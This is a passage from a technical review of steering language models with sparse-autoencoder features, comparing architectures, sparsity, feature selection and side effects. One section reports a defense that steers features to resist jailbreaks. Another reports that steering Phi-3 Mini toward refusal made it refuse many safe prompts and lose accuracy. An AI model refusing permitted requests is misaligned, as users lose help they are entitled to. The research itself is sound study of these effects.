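Whether ReLU or top-k steers better depends on the selection method. Top-k is better in two of the three models with the output score, while ReLU is better in two of the three with token confidence. The Gated SAEs for Gemma-2-9B rank best among the architectures under one method and worst under the other. Wang and colleagues write that token confidence consistently beats the output score across architectures, but it does worse in three of the fifteen cells.

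BatchTopK benefits most from token confidence overall, and Wang and colleagues report that its improvement is the most stable. It is unclear why it gains so much more than top-k, since the two rules differ only in how they divide the active features among tokens, and they steered about equally well before selection.

Chance may be part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues tried several selections for each SAE, some with only one feature from each end of the ranking, and kept whichever steered best. The best of several noisy results tends to be too high. The score for a selection of one or two features is also based on very few answers, compared with the 500 used to score each SAE before selection.

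A large change in token confidence doesn't show that a feature is selective, because a feature that disturbs many concepts at once will also change next-token probabilities. When Mueller and colleagues chose features for their influence on the output, the effects grew but selectivity fell slightly. The worst of the features that disturb many concepts would get lower AxBench ratings for disfluent or irrelevant answers, but a feature that changes the sentiment of an otherwise good answer would not.

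### Interpretability and steering at each level of L0

Before any selection, Wang and colleagues asked whether SAEs with more interpretable features also steer better. They scored interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from passages that activate it, then use that description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

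They compared the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores using Kendall's rank coefficient, which is roughly the share of SAE pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. A pair agrees if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. Across all 90 SAEs, the coefficient was 0.298, so about 65% of pairs agreed.

| Approximate L0 | Coefficient before selection | Coefficient after selection by token confidence |
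|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |

Each coefficient compares SAEs of similar L0 with one another. The 0.54 in the first row means that among the sparsest SAEs, the more interpretable ones usually had higher steering scores. This doesn't mean that sparse SAEs steer better, because all of the sparsest SAEs could still steer worse than those with an L0 of 820.

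The trend is also uncertain because each row includes only 15 SAEs, five for each language model, and only the value of 0.54 is clearly different from zero. Each row also mixes the three models, so some of the agreement may reflect one model being easier both to steer and to interpret, rather than differences between architectures.

The coefficients within each architecture are weak evidence about the effect of L0 itself. Interpretability was generally highest at low L0, so the coefficients of 0.36 for ReLU and 0.39 for top-k suggest that these SAEs probably steered somewhat better when they were sparse. Gated SAEs were the exception, with a coefficient of −0.20. Each group also mixes the three models, so differences between models could again account for part of the result.

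After the researchers selected features by token confidence, the overall coefficient fell to 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Interpretability scores therefore don't help much in choosing an SAE once the researcher selects features by their effects. Top-k SAEs were an exception. Their coefficient rose to 0.47, while that of ReLU SAEs fell to −0.10.

### The reply to AxBench

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They used the same kind of SAE but chose and labeled the features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". AxBench had relied on descriptions written by a language model.

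For each feature and post, they calculate the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If the share is above a threshold, they count this as a prediction that the post has a given tag. They then compare the predictions with the real tags, using the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + w\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} .$$

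Here $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag and $\pi_0$ is a constant, which Jørgensen and Hansen set to 0.001. For a tag that appears on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative. A feature that is often active on other topics gets a low score, so the method favors features with little entanglement in representation. Jørgensen and Hansen had a different reason for the setting: they expected many false positives to be missing tags, because people often leave out a post's minor topics.

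They drop rare tags and features with a very low output score, then keep the 50 best matches. They also tune the steering strength for each feature, whereas the original benchmark, by their account, used one strength for all of them.

On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums steered about as well as the benchmark's LoRA reference but worse than prompting. The better labels explain some of the improvement, since prompting scores also rose when the target was a simple tag. They don't explain all of it, because when Jørgensen and Hansen kept the old labels in a separate test, features chosen by their method steered better than features chosen at random, even without the filter for output score.

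These scores might even be a little low, because the judge sometimes missed the concept. For example, a model steered with an ornithology feature was asked for the history of Walt Disney and described him as a mousy-looking bird who grew up among finches. The judge gave this answer a concept score of 0.

The main results come from extremely sparse SAEs, with about 131,000 features and an L0 of only 10 or 11. Replacing them with denser Gemma Scope SAEs made little difference to steering. This counts against Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's conjecture that low L0 helps explain poor steering, since they would expect badly mixed features at an L0 of 10, but it doesn't refute it. A search through 131,000 features may find the few that are fairly clean, and the AxBench score could miss a mixture of related concepts, such as baseball and other sports.

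Jørgensen and Hansen's findings may be compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, although Jørgensen and Hansen read the latter as favoring low L0 and see a conflict. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability predicts steering better among sparse SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen found that interpretable features can steer well from either sparse or denser SAEs, which concerns how high the steering scores are, not how strongly they correlate with interpretability.

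The two studies also tested different sparsity levels and different kinds of features. An L0 of 10 is far below that of Wang and colleagues' sparsest SAEs, which is about 50. Wang and colleagues scored randomly chosen features with machine-written descriptions, while Jørgensen and Hansen scored the features that best matched everyday topics. L0 could affect results for typical features but not for the best matches.

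Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope SAEs. Those SAEs use top-k, but the language model is different too, so the failure is weak evidence about the effect of the activation rule.

### L0 in a defense against jailbreaks

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They compared how active each feature was on the words of a harmful request when the request appeared by itself and when the same words appeared inside a jailbreak. They kept the features that shifted consistently, and steered by moving those features back by a multiple of the average shift.

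Besides safety, this study measures some side effects by tracking general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and fluency. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on a scale from 0 to 100. In the middle row, no measure of usefulness may fall by more than ten points, while in the last row only safety is considered.

| Gemma-2-9B | Safety | Instruction following | General knowledge | Fluency |
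|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 56.2 | 81.1 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| Limited loss of usefulness | 70.5 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 99.9 |
| Highest safety | 98.9 | 24.3 | 41.5 | 0.0 |

Instruction following declined first in all four models that Assogba and colleagues tested. They suggest that resisting jailbreaks and following instructions are closely linked. If so, some of the damage may come from how the model represents the two behaviors, and an SAE with less entangled features would not remove that part.

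They then repeated the experiment with 13 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sparsity. Neither L0 nor reconstruction quality was consistently related to the balance between safety and usefulness. Assogba and colleagues conclude that whether an SAE contains useful directions for the task at the chosen layer matters more, though they still expect very poor reconstruction or highly entangled features to do harm. The 13 SAEs are spread over models of two sizes, so the experiment could easily miss a weak effect of L0.

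The number of features may also hide an effect. A strong defense often required steering tens or hundreds of features at once, which for fixed settings is the same as adding one fixed vector to the activation. If each feature contains small parts of unrelated concepts, some of these parts may cancel in the sum. This cancellation can't happen when steering with a single feature, so the result may not apply there.

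Feature selection had a clearer effect. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, the balance between safety and usefulness worsened when Assogba and colleagues compared whole prompts instead of matching words, and when they dropped the statistical test for consistent shifts. Usefulness collapsed when they made both changes. With the full method, a Llama Scope SAE raised safety from 67.5 to 74.1 within the ten-point limit. Adding the average activation difference without an SAE brought no improvement within that limit. Llama Scope features can therefore steer this model, at least in combination.

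### The same activation rule with and without sparsity

In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) kept the ReLU rule and changed the training penalty. They trained one set of autoencoders with the usual L1 penalty on the sum of the feature values and another with an L2 penalty, which in its standard form applies to the sum of their squares.

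Only the L1 penalty produces real sparsity. For a single feature that should have the value $a$, the L1 loss is lowest at $a - \lambda/2$, which reaches zero when $a$ is small. With the L2 penalty, the loss is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $z = a/(1+\lambda)$. This value is smaller than $a$ but never zero, so the penalty weakens all features without switching any of them off.

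The autoencoders are applied to the queries in one attention layer, rather than to the residual stream as in most steering studies. A query is the vector used to select what information a token receives from earlier tokens. Each attention head has its own small autoencoder with 256 or 512 features.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas also used a different steering method. They had versions of Qwen, Phi and Llama with up to 8 billion parameters describe a path through a grid with walls. They averaged the feature values over examples of short, safe and long paths to get a prototype for each type. To steer toward short paths, they adjusted all the features in small steps, moving the values closer to the short-path prototype relative to the other two.

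They measured side effects as drift, the change in distance to the two non-target prototypes. Drift was lower with the L1 penalty than with the L2 penalty for all three models and all three types of path. The difference was largest at the stronger of two penalty settings, where drift with L2 was up to 4.9 times as high. Steering reached its targets about equally well with both penalties.

This supports the idea that sparsity reduces entanglement in effect when the activation rule is held constant. However, the drift is a distance between feature values inside each autoencoder, not a change in the text. Because the two kinds of autoencoder have different feature spaces, these distances may not be fully comparable even after normalization. The experiment also compares sparse features with features trained without pressure to be sparse, so it doesn't show whether an L0 of 50 is better than one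 of 200.

In the same study, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas applied their steering method both to the sparse features and directly to the queries, without an autoencoder. This comparison gives some idea of the effect on text. The table shows how often the resulting path broke the rules, for example by entering a wall, averaged over the three types of path.

| Model | Steering the queries directly | Steering sparse features |
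|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 55.1% | 52.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 42.7% |

The sparse features reduced the rate of broken rules in every model, but only by two to five percentage points. They also raised success rates, by at most 1.5 points for any model and type of path. Both gains were much smaller than one might expect from the 4.9-fold difference in drift.

### Tests of unintended effects

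The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) includes direct tests for unintended effects. One, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features that matter most to a given probe and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to probes for related classes.

Let $a_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and let $a_{j|i}$ be its accuracy after the removal of the features for class $i$. With $m$ classes, the comparison can be written as

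$$\text{TPP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\,(a_i - a_{i|i}) \;-\; \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}\,(a_j - a_{j|i}) .$$

If accuracy falls by 25 percentage points for the intended class and by 5 for the others, the score is 0.20. It is also 0.20 if accuracy falls by 40 and 20 points, although the side effect is then half as large as the intended effect rather than a fifth. Unlike the selectivity ratio of Mueller and colleagues, the score is higher for stronger effects as well as for more selective ones.

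The test could in principle show whether ReLU or top-k features have fewer side effects at the same L0. But in Chanin's audit, the score of a single SAE varied so much between random seeds that one run per architecture could not establish a difference of 10% or 20%. The test also only removes features, and amplifying them may have different side effects.

The top-k family has its clearest advantage in spurious correlation removal, which switches off the features for a misleading cue. Korznikov and colleagues compared architectures at an L0 of 70, and BatchTopK scored about twice as high as ReLU on Gemma-2-2B and 1.7 times as high on Llama-3-8B. Sparsity can't explain these differences because it was the same for both architectures. A high score requires separate features for the cue and the real task, so it reflects entanglement more directly than the AxBench scores do, where ReLU and BatchTopK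 were about equal before selection.

Wang and colleagues also tested their 90 SAEs on RAVEL, which changes one attribute of an entity and checks that the others stay the same. On Gemma-2-2B, the RAVEL score improved as L0 rose to moderate levels, while interpretability was best at low L0. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that a very low L0 makes features mix concepts.

On Qwen-2.5-3B, however, all architectures at all L0 levels had RAVEL scores between about 0.495 and 0.500. The RAVEL score averages two parts, one for changing the intended attribute and one for preserving the others. An intervention that changes nothing scores 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, which gives 0.5. The interventions on Qwen may therefore have had almost no effect, in which case these scores can't be used to determine which SAE is more selective.

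## Whether a feature that detects a concept also controls it

Choosing features by their effect on the output raised steering scores more than changing the SAE's architecture or L0 did. One likely reason is that few features are good at both detecting a concept and making the model produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measured how well features do each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

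### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues first list the tokens that a feature promotes. They use the logit lens, which treats the feature's decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation and applies the model's last step to it. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the 20 highest-scoring tokens form the feature's list, $\ell$.

The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. From each of 20 to 100 sentences, Arad and colleagues take the token on which the feature is most active. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also in $\ell$:

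$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|} .$$

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the activation of the most active feature on that text. They then find the token from $\ell$ that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With $p$ as its probability, $r$ as its rank and $|V|$ as the size of the vocabulary, the score is

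$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}, \qquad P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p .$$

Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that steering gives to the feature's best token.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. It is active on the word "primary", but moderate steering with it did not visibly change the text. Strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

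Among 100 random features from each layer, most had at least one score near zero. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. Features in between had low scores on both. A few features scored high on both, but they often promoted a word that goes with the concept instead of the concept itself. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write about "lenses".

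Removing features with low output scores improved steering. On average, an unfiltered feature produced 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from its list in each 20-token continuation, while a feature with an output score of at least 0.9 produced 1.1 to 1.4. This test favors the output score because both use the same list of tokens, so the AxBench results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B are better evidence.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
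|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as AxBench reported | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering the features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31 compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold gain they describe is relative to the scores AxBench had reported. They suggest that their unfiltered run scored higher than AxBench's because they sampled different instructions or because the language model that judges the answers is unstable.

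AxBench also pairs each concept with one feature, so filtering out a feature removes its concept too. The filtered score averages only the remaining concepts, while the LoRA and prompting scores cover every concept. The filter identifies features that can steer, but it doesn't help a researcher whose concept has no such feature.

### Clean detectors with several effects

Mueller and colleagues suggest that this distinction may explain why features that looked clean by correlational scores changed several concepts when steered. They chose the features by how well activations matched labels on the input, which favors input features. If other features control the output, a feature that detects one concept cleanly may still change others when steered.

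The "primary" feature suggests how this could happen. Raising it made the model continue as though it had just read the word "primary". Similarly, raising a feature that detects scientific text might make the model write whatever usually follows such text, including its typical tense and voice, so the feature would have a broad effect even though it detects scientific text precisely.

However, a low output score mainly predicts weak steering, and steering with Mueller and colleagues' features did raise the target concepts. The scores also depend on a short list of tokens, which can represent "hair" better than past tense, because almost any verb can be in the past tense. The distinction between detecting and controlling a concept therefore explains failed steering better than it explains side effects.

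Researchers could test the explanation by choosing features according to their effect on the output and seeing whether selectivity improves. Mueller and colleagues chose features by gradients as a check, and the effects were larger but slightly less selective, which counts against the explanation. However, this method multiplies a feature's influence by its activation, so it misses features that are inactive on the sentences used, even if they could control a concept.

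A stricter test would compare good detectors with good output features from the same SAE, at strengths that raise the target concept by the same amount. If the explanation is right, the output features should change other concepts less. Repeating the test in later layers, where output features are more common, would show whether the middle layer Mueller and colleagues used was part of the problem.

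### How a feature's effect changes with steering strength

Even a feature that affects the output may not do what its label suggests. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (May 2026) argues that such a label may describe when a feature is active but not what it causes.

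The study steered instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B at several strengths, using one feature, several features together, or random directions that changed the activation by the same amount. The researchers picked features that were especially active when the models answered introspective questions, such as what fascinates them. For comparison, they steered the models on practical tasks such as writing a recipe.

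In Qwen, the texts that most activated one feature were the model's disclaimers that it has no personal thoughts or emotions. The researchers asked the model questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 96 answers at each steering strength. A strength of 500 is about a third of the length of a typical activation.

| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
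| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Raising the feature removed disclaimers, which should not have happened if the feature simply produced them. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. But only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength passed a check on repeated phrases and vocabulary variety, compared with 89 without steering, so some of the change was a loss of coherence.

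The result for a similar feature in Gemma is cleaner. Steering at a strength of −200 reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%. The text stayed about as varied as before. The study describes the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but every answer used that voice, so 61.1% of answers had both. The feature is therefore entangled in effect, since steering it changed both the disclaimers and the voice.

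These examples don't show how common the problem is. The researchers screened 50 Qwen features for a coherent switch to another style and found one candidate, which they rejected on inspection. They caution that the screen could easily have missed real cases because Qwen's text was already deteriorating at the strengths needed to change its style. The labels also came from the study's own collection of answers, and a broader set of texts might have revealed the second style.

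Random directions help show whether side effects come only from steering the model too strongly. On practical tasks in Llama, lowering one feature reduced the variety of words to 27% of normal, while steering by the same amount in random directions left it at 90%. In Qwen, lowering a single feature and steering in random directions both reduced it to 65%. The choice of direction mattered in Llama but, by this measure, not in Qwen.

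Lowering three particular features together in Qwen had a more specific effect. In 7 of 72 answers, the model kept the form of a recipe or other task but filled parts of it with meaningless codes. This happened in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions, and in none of 360 answers when the researchers lowered other sets of three features.

The study also found that common checks for broken text, which look for loops and very short answers, detected no problems in some conditions where word variety had fallen to a third of normal. Researchers who rely on those checks may mistake damaged text for successful steering.

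### How consistent effects are across contexts

The output score uses a single neutral prompt, but a feature may do something else in another context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, a July 2026 study, mapped this variation by removing the same feature in many contexts. They ran Gemma-2-2B on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, and recorded the change in the logits:

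$$\Delta_f^{(c)} = \text{logits}\big(\hat{x}^{(c)} \text{ without } f\big) - \text{logits}\big(\hat{x}^{(c)}\big).$$

Here $c$ is the context. Each $\Delta_f^{(c)}$ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. To see whether a feature always has the same kind of effect, Hoang and colleagues average the cosine similarity between its effects in $n$ different contexts:

$$C_f = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{c \neq c'} \cos\big(\Delta_f^{(c)}, \Delta_f^{(c')}\big).$$

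A value near 1 means removing the feature changes the logits in the same direction every time, though perhaps by different amounts. If the effects don't share one direction, further tests check whether they still follow a simple pattern, such as varying within a few dimensions.

The study covers ReLU, top-k and Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 features each. One group of features came from a task that relies on facts the model learned in training about which country each city is in. The table includes only features with measurable effects in at least eight contexts.

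| SAE | Features | One consistent direction | Effects within a few dimensions | Diffuse or no clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.1%) | 14.0% | 85.8% |
| Top-k | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% | 61.5% |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% | 69.2% |

Only 25 of these 10,632 features had one consistent direction. In a second group, drawn from tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only 3 of 239 features had one. Features in the second group still affected the model's performance. Removing nine of them from the top-k SAE lowered accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparable features at random lowered it to 93.6% on average.

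Hoang and colleagues did not compare the effects with written labels, so these numbers do not measure how often labels are wrong. A varying effect also does not prove entanglement. A feature that represents only the past tense might promote "walked" in one sentence and "said" in another, which are different directions in the logits but the same concept. An entangled feature can also have a consistent effect, for example if it always promotes both past tense and positive sentiment.

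The top-k features had more structured effects than the ReLU features, but the study doesn't isolate the activation rule as the cause. It also measures the effect of removing a feature, and strongly increasing one might have a more uniform effect. A good result on one prompt is not enough to justify choosing a feature. A researcher should test the feature on several prompts and measure its effect on the concept as well as on particular tokens.

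### Steering with many features

Because SAEs often split a concept over several features, some methods steer with hundreds of features at once. They compare texts that have the desired property with texts that don't, rank the features by a statistic, and steer with the top $k$ (not the $k$ of a top-k SAE, which is the number of active features). *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, August 2026) tested whether this ranking picks the best features.

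They ranked features with four methods, based on statistics such as the difference in a feature's average activation or in how often it is active. The tasks were to make text less toxic, to change its sentiment, and to handle conflicts between the prompt and what the model had learned. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, they increased the number of features, $k$, from 100 to 1,500. Success usually rose quickly and then leveled off or fell, and no method improved steadily. Beyond some point, additional features evidently had little effect or worked against the goal.

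Liu and colleagues also built 32 sets of 100 features, each combining the top 50 with another 50 drawn at random from those ranked between 50 and 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100. This suggests that the ranking isn't optimal, although a few of the 32 could have done better by chance.

They attribute the problem partly to feature splitting. If several features share a concept, one may rank high while another that steers just as well ranks low because it is active less often or less strongly. Their method therefore works in three steps:

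1. Take the highest-ranked features as a core.
2. For each core feature, add the features with the most similar directions from a larger pool of candidates, until the set has $k$ features.
3. Multiply the strength of each added feature by its cosine similarity to the closest core feature.

This improved the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method. The median gain was about 1.2 percentage points, and the largest was 4.5. On Gemma-3-12B, success improved in 11 of 12 cases.

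Similarity seems to matter. In a separate comparison on toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, with features ranked by average activation, the core with similar features succeeded in 70.2% of cases, compared with 67.0% for the core with random features from the same pool and 65.6% for the core alone.

But similar directions don't always belong to one split concept. In examples from Liu and colleagues, a feature for anger was matched with one for profanity at a cosine similarity of 0.20, and a feature for differing values in relationships was matched with one for programming errors at 0.44. The unrelated pair was more similar, so cosine similarity is an imperfect guide to which features share a concept. Similar directions can also be a sign that features mix concepts, in which case adding more of them could cause side effects. Liu and colleagues found that fluency hardly changed, but they did not measure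 effects on other concepts.

### Refusal in Phi-3 Mini

A feature that strongly controls its target can still do a lot of damage elsewhere. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that would make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests more often. They chose one from a top-k SAE by testing how much it increased refusals, then clamped it to a high value and added back the reconstruction error.

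| Measure | No steering | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

More refusals of safe prompts are an unsurprising side effect. The losses in knowledge and math are harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to those tests, only more wrong answers. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, the model chose option C far more often than any other. Accuracy fell in every broad subject category, including subjects unrelated to safety.

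A system prompt with an instruction to consider safety had much milder side effects. It raised refusals of unsafe prompts to only 69.5%, but scores stayed at 68.0% for general knowledge and 83.5% for math.

To test whether refusal itself caused the drop in test scores, O'Brien and colleagues also steered with a feature for Western philosophy. This made the model bring up philosophy in unrelated answers, and test scores fell by similar or even larger amounts, so the damage isn't specific to refusal. It could occur because these two features affect many concepts, or because any strong steering at that layer does damage. Steering with random directions of the same size could help distinguish these explanations.

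The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a different SAE. Steering raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0%, but scores fell from 68.0% to 59.1% on general knowledge and from 78.9% to 60.7% on math.

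## How reliable features are across contexts, training runs and models

Most steering results so far come from one SAE, one language model and a limited set of prompts. A researcher who wants to rely on a feature needs to know whether it steers the same way in different contexts, whether it leaves other features alone, whether it would reappear if the SAE were retrained, and whether findings on one model hold for another. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, it could have the same effect in every context but disturb the same twenty other features each time.

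### Consistency across contexts and spread to other features

Duan measured consistency and spread for 300 features in each of four settings: ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and top-k SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The contexts for each feature were 48-token Wikipedia passages, including some where the feature was very active, some where it was weak or inactive, and some chosen at random.

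Let $\Delta\ell_i$ be the change in the logits that steering causes in context $i$, and let $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ be the average change over all $n$ contexts. The feature's stability is

$$S_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell})\big| .$$

A stability of 1 means that steering changes the logits along the same line in every context. Because of the absolute value, exactly opposite effects also count as consistent. A signed version omits the absolute value and penalizes opposite effects.

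To measure collateral spread, Duan applies a second SAE at a later layer and tracks a fixed panel of its frequently active features. Let $C_f$ be the average number of panel features whose values change by more than 0.05, and $E_f$ the average length of the change in the logits. The main score is $C_f / E_f$, the collateral per unit of effect. Dividing by $E_f$ keeps a feature from getting a low score just because it has little effect. For example, a feature that changes six panel features and changes the logits by 12 scores 0.5.

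This score counts every panel feature that changes, even one for the same concept as the steered feature. If steering a sentiment feature at layer 12 raises a sentiment feature at layer 16, the score counts that increase as collateral. The selectivity score of Mueller and colleagues avoids this problem but requires labeled concepts.

Duan also steered at a strength of only 1, which moves an activation by 1 in Gemma Scope. Jørgensen and Hansen used much larger strengths.

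### Predicting side effects before steering

Duan's main question was whether cheap statistics can identify well-behaved features in advance. The statistics include:

- decoder crowding, the average absolute cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbors
- how often the feature is active, and which features are active alongside it
- the direct-logit footprint, which is how much the decoder direction would change the logits if it skipped the remaining layers

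A linear model trained on some features predicted the side effects of the rest. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects when the model used all statistics except activation strength.

| Setting | Signed stability | Number of panel features moved | Strongest single statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ReLU | 0.55 | 0.56 | Decoder crowding (0.47 with number moved) |
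| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct-logit footprint (0.39 with number moved) |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder vector (0.35 with stability) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top-k | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct-logit footprint (0.46 with number moved) |

The predictions were better than those from activation frequency alone in every setting, with the smallest improvement in Gemma-2-2B. But no single statistic was best in every setting, so a rule such as "avoid crowded features" may not carry over from GPT-2 to another model.

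Some of these correlations may reflect only effect size. A feature that changes the logits a lot will usually push more panel features past the 0.05 threshold. Duan controlled for effect size and natural activation strength in the stability results, and the predictions still worked in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, but not in Gemma. The check did not cover the number of features moved.

Duan then used the predictions to choose features for steering. The model ranked features it had not seen before, and Duan steered new passages with the highest-ranked ("clean") and lowest-ranked ("messy") groups, each containing 25 to 32 features. The table shows the main comparison in each setting.

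| Setting | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral per effect, clean | Collateral per effect, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both stability and collateral. The differences in stability for Gemma and Llama, and in collateral for Pythia, could be due to chance. Llama had the clearest reduction in collateral, about a quarter, and its clean and messy features had effects of nearly equal size. Gemma's reduction was statistically significant but only 4%, and its two groups differed slightly in effect size. Pythia's clean features had larger effects than its messy ones, which makes its gain in stability harder to interpret.

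Duan also tried strengths of 0.5 and 2 in GPT-2. Stability still improved at both, but the improvement in collateral effects was weaker at 2. This is a concern because practical steering often uses much higher strengths.

The table doesn't establish that features become less consistent as models grow. Stability is almost 0.9 in the 70-million-parameter model and about 0.2 in the 8-billion-parameter one, but the SAE type and the steering point also differ between models. Only one layer follows the steering point in Pythia, compared with four in GPT-2, 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama. With a single layer left, the added vector reaches the output almost directly, so its effect should be similar in every context. The collateral scores are even harder to compare, because each setting has its own panel, feature scale and logit scale.

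In one test, Duan kept the Llama model fixed but replaced its SAEs, which had 32,000 features, with SAEs that had 128,000. The statistics still predicted side effects, but screening improved stability instead of collateral, and only when it used the direct-logit statistics. The benefit of screening therefore depends on the SAE as well as the model.

### Crowded directions and steering strength

*Look Before You Steer* examines how hard a researcher has to push a feature before the model's behavior changes. It defines a feature's steerability threshold as the smallest tested strength that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points:

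$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\} .$$

Here $B$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses. If the model refuses 30% without steering, $\alpha^*$ is the lowest strength at which it refuses at least 40%. The tested strengths range from 0.25 to 20, and for some features, none of them reaches the threshold.

The main predictor is neighbor density, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbors. The table shows the rank correlation between density and $\alpha^*$ among features that reached the threshold. A negative value means that features with higher density tended to need a smaller $\alpha^*$.

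| Model | SAE | Layer (depth in the model) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU, 16,000 features | 20 (77%) | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU, 65,000 features | 20 (77%) | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU, 16,000 features | 22 (85%) | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B | JumpReLU, 16,000 features | 24 (92%) | −0.125 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-9B | JumpReLU, 16,000 features | 20 (48%) | −0.546 |
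| Gemma-2-9B | JumpReLU, 16,000 features | 36 (86%) | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BatchTopK, 131,000 features | 15 (47%) | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BatchTopK, 131,000 features | 23 (72%) | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK, 33,000 features | 18 (about 50%) | about 0.01 |

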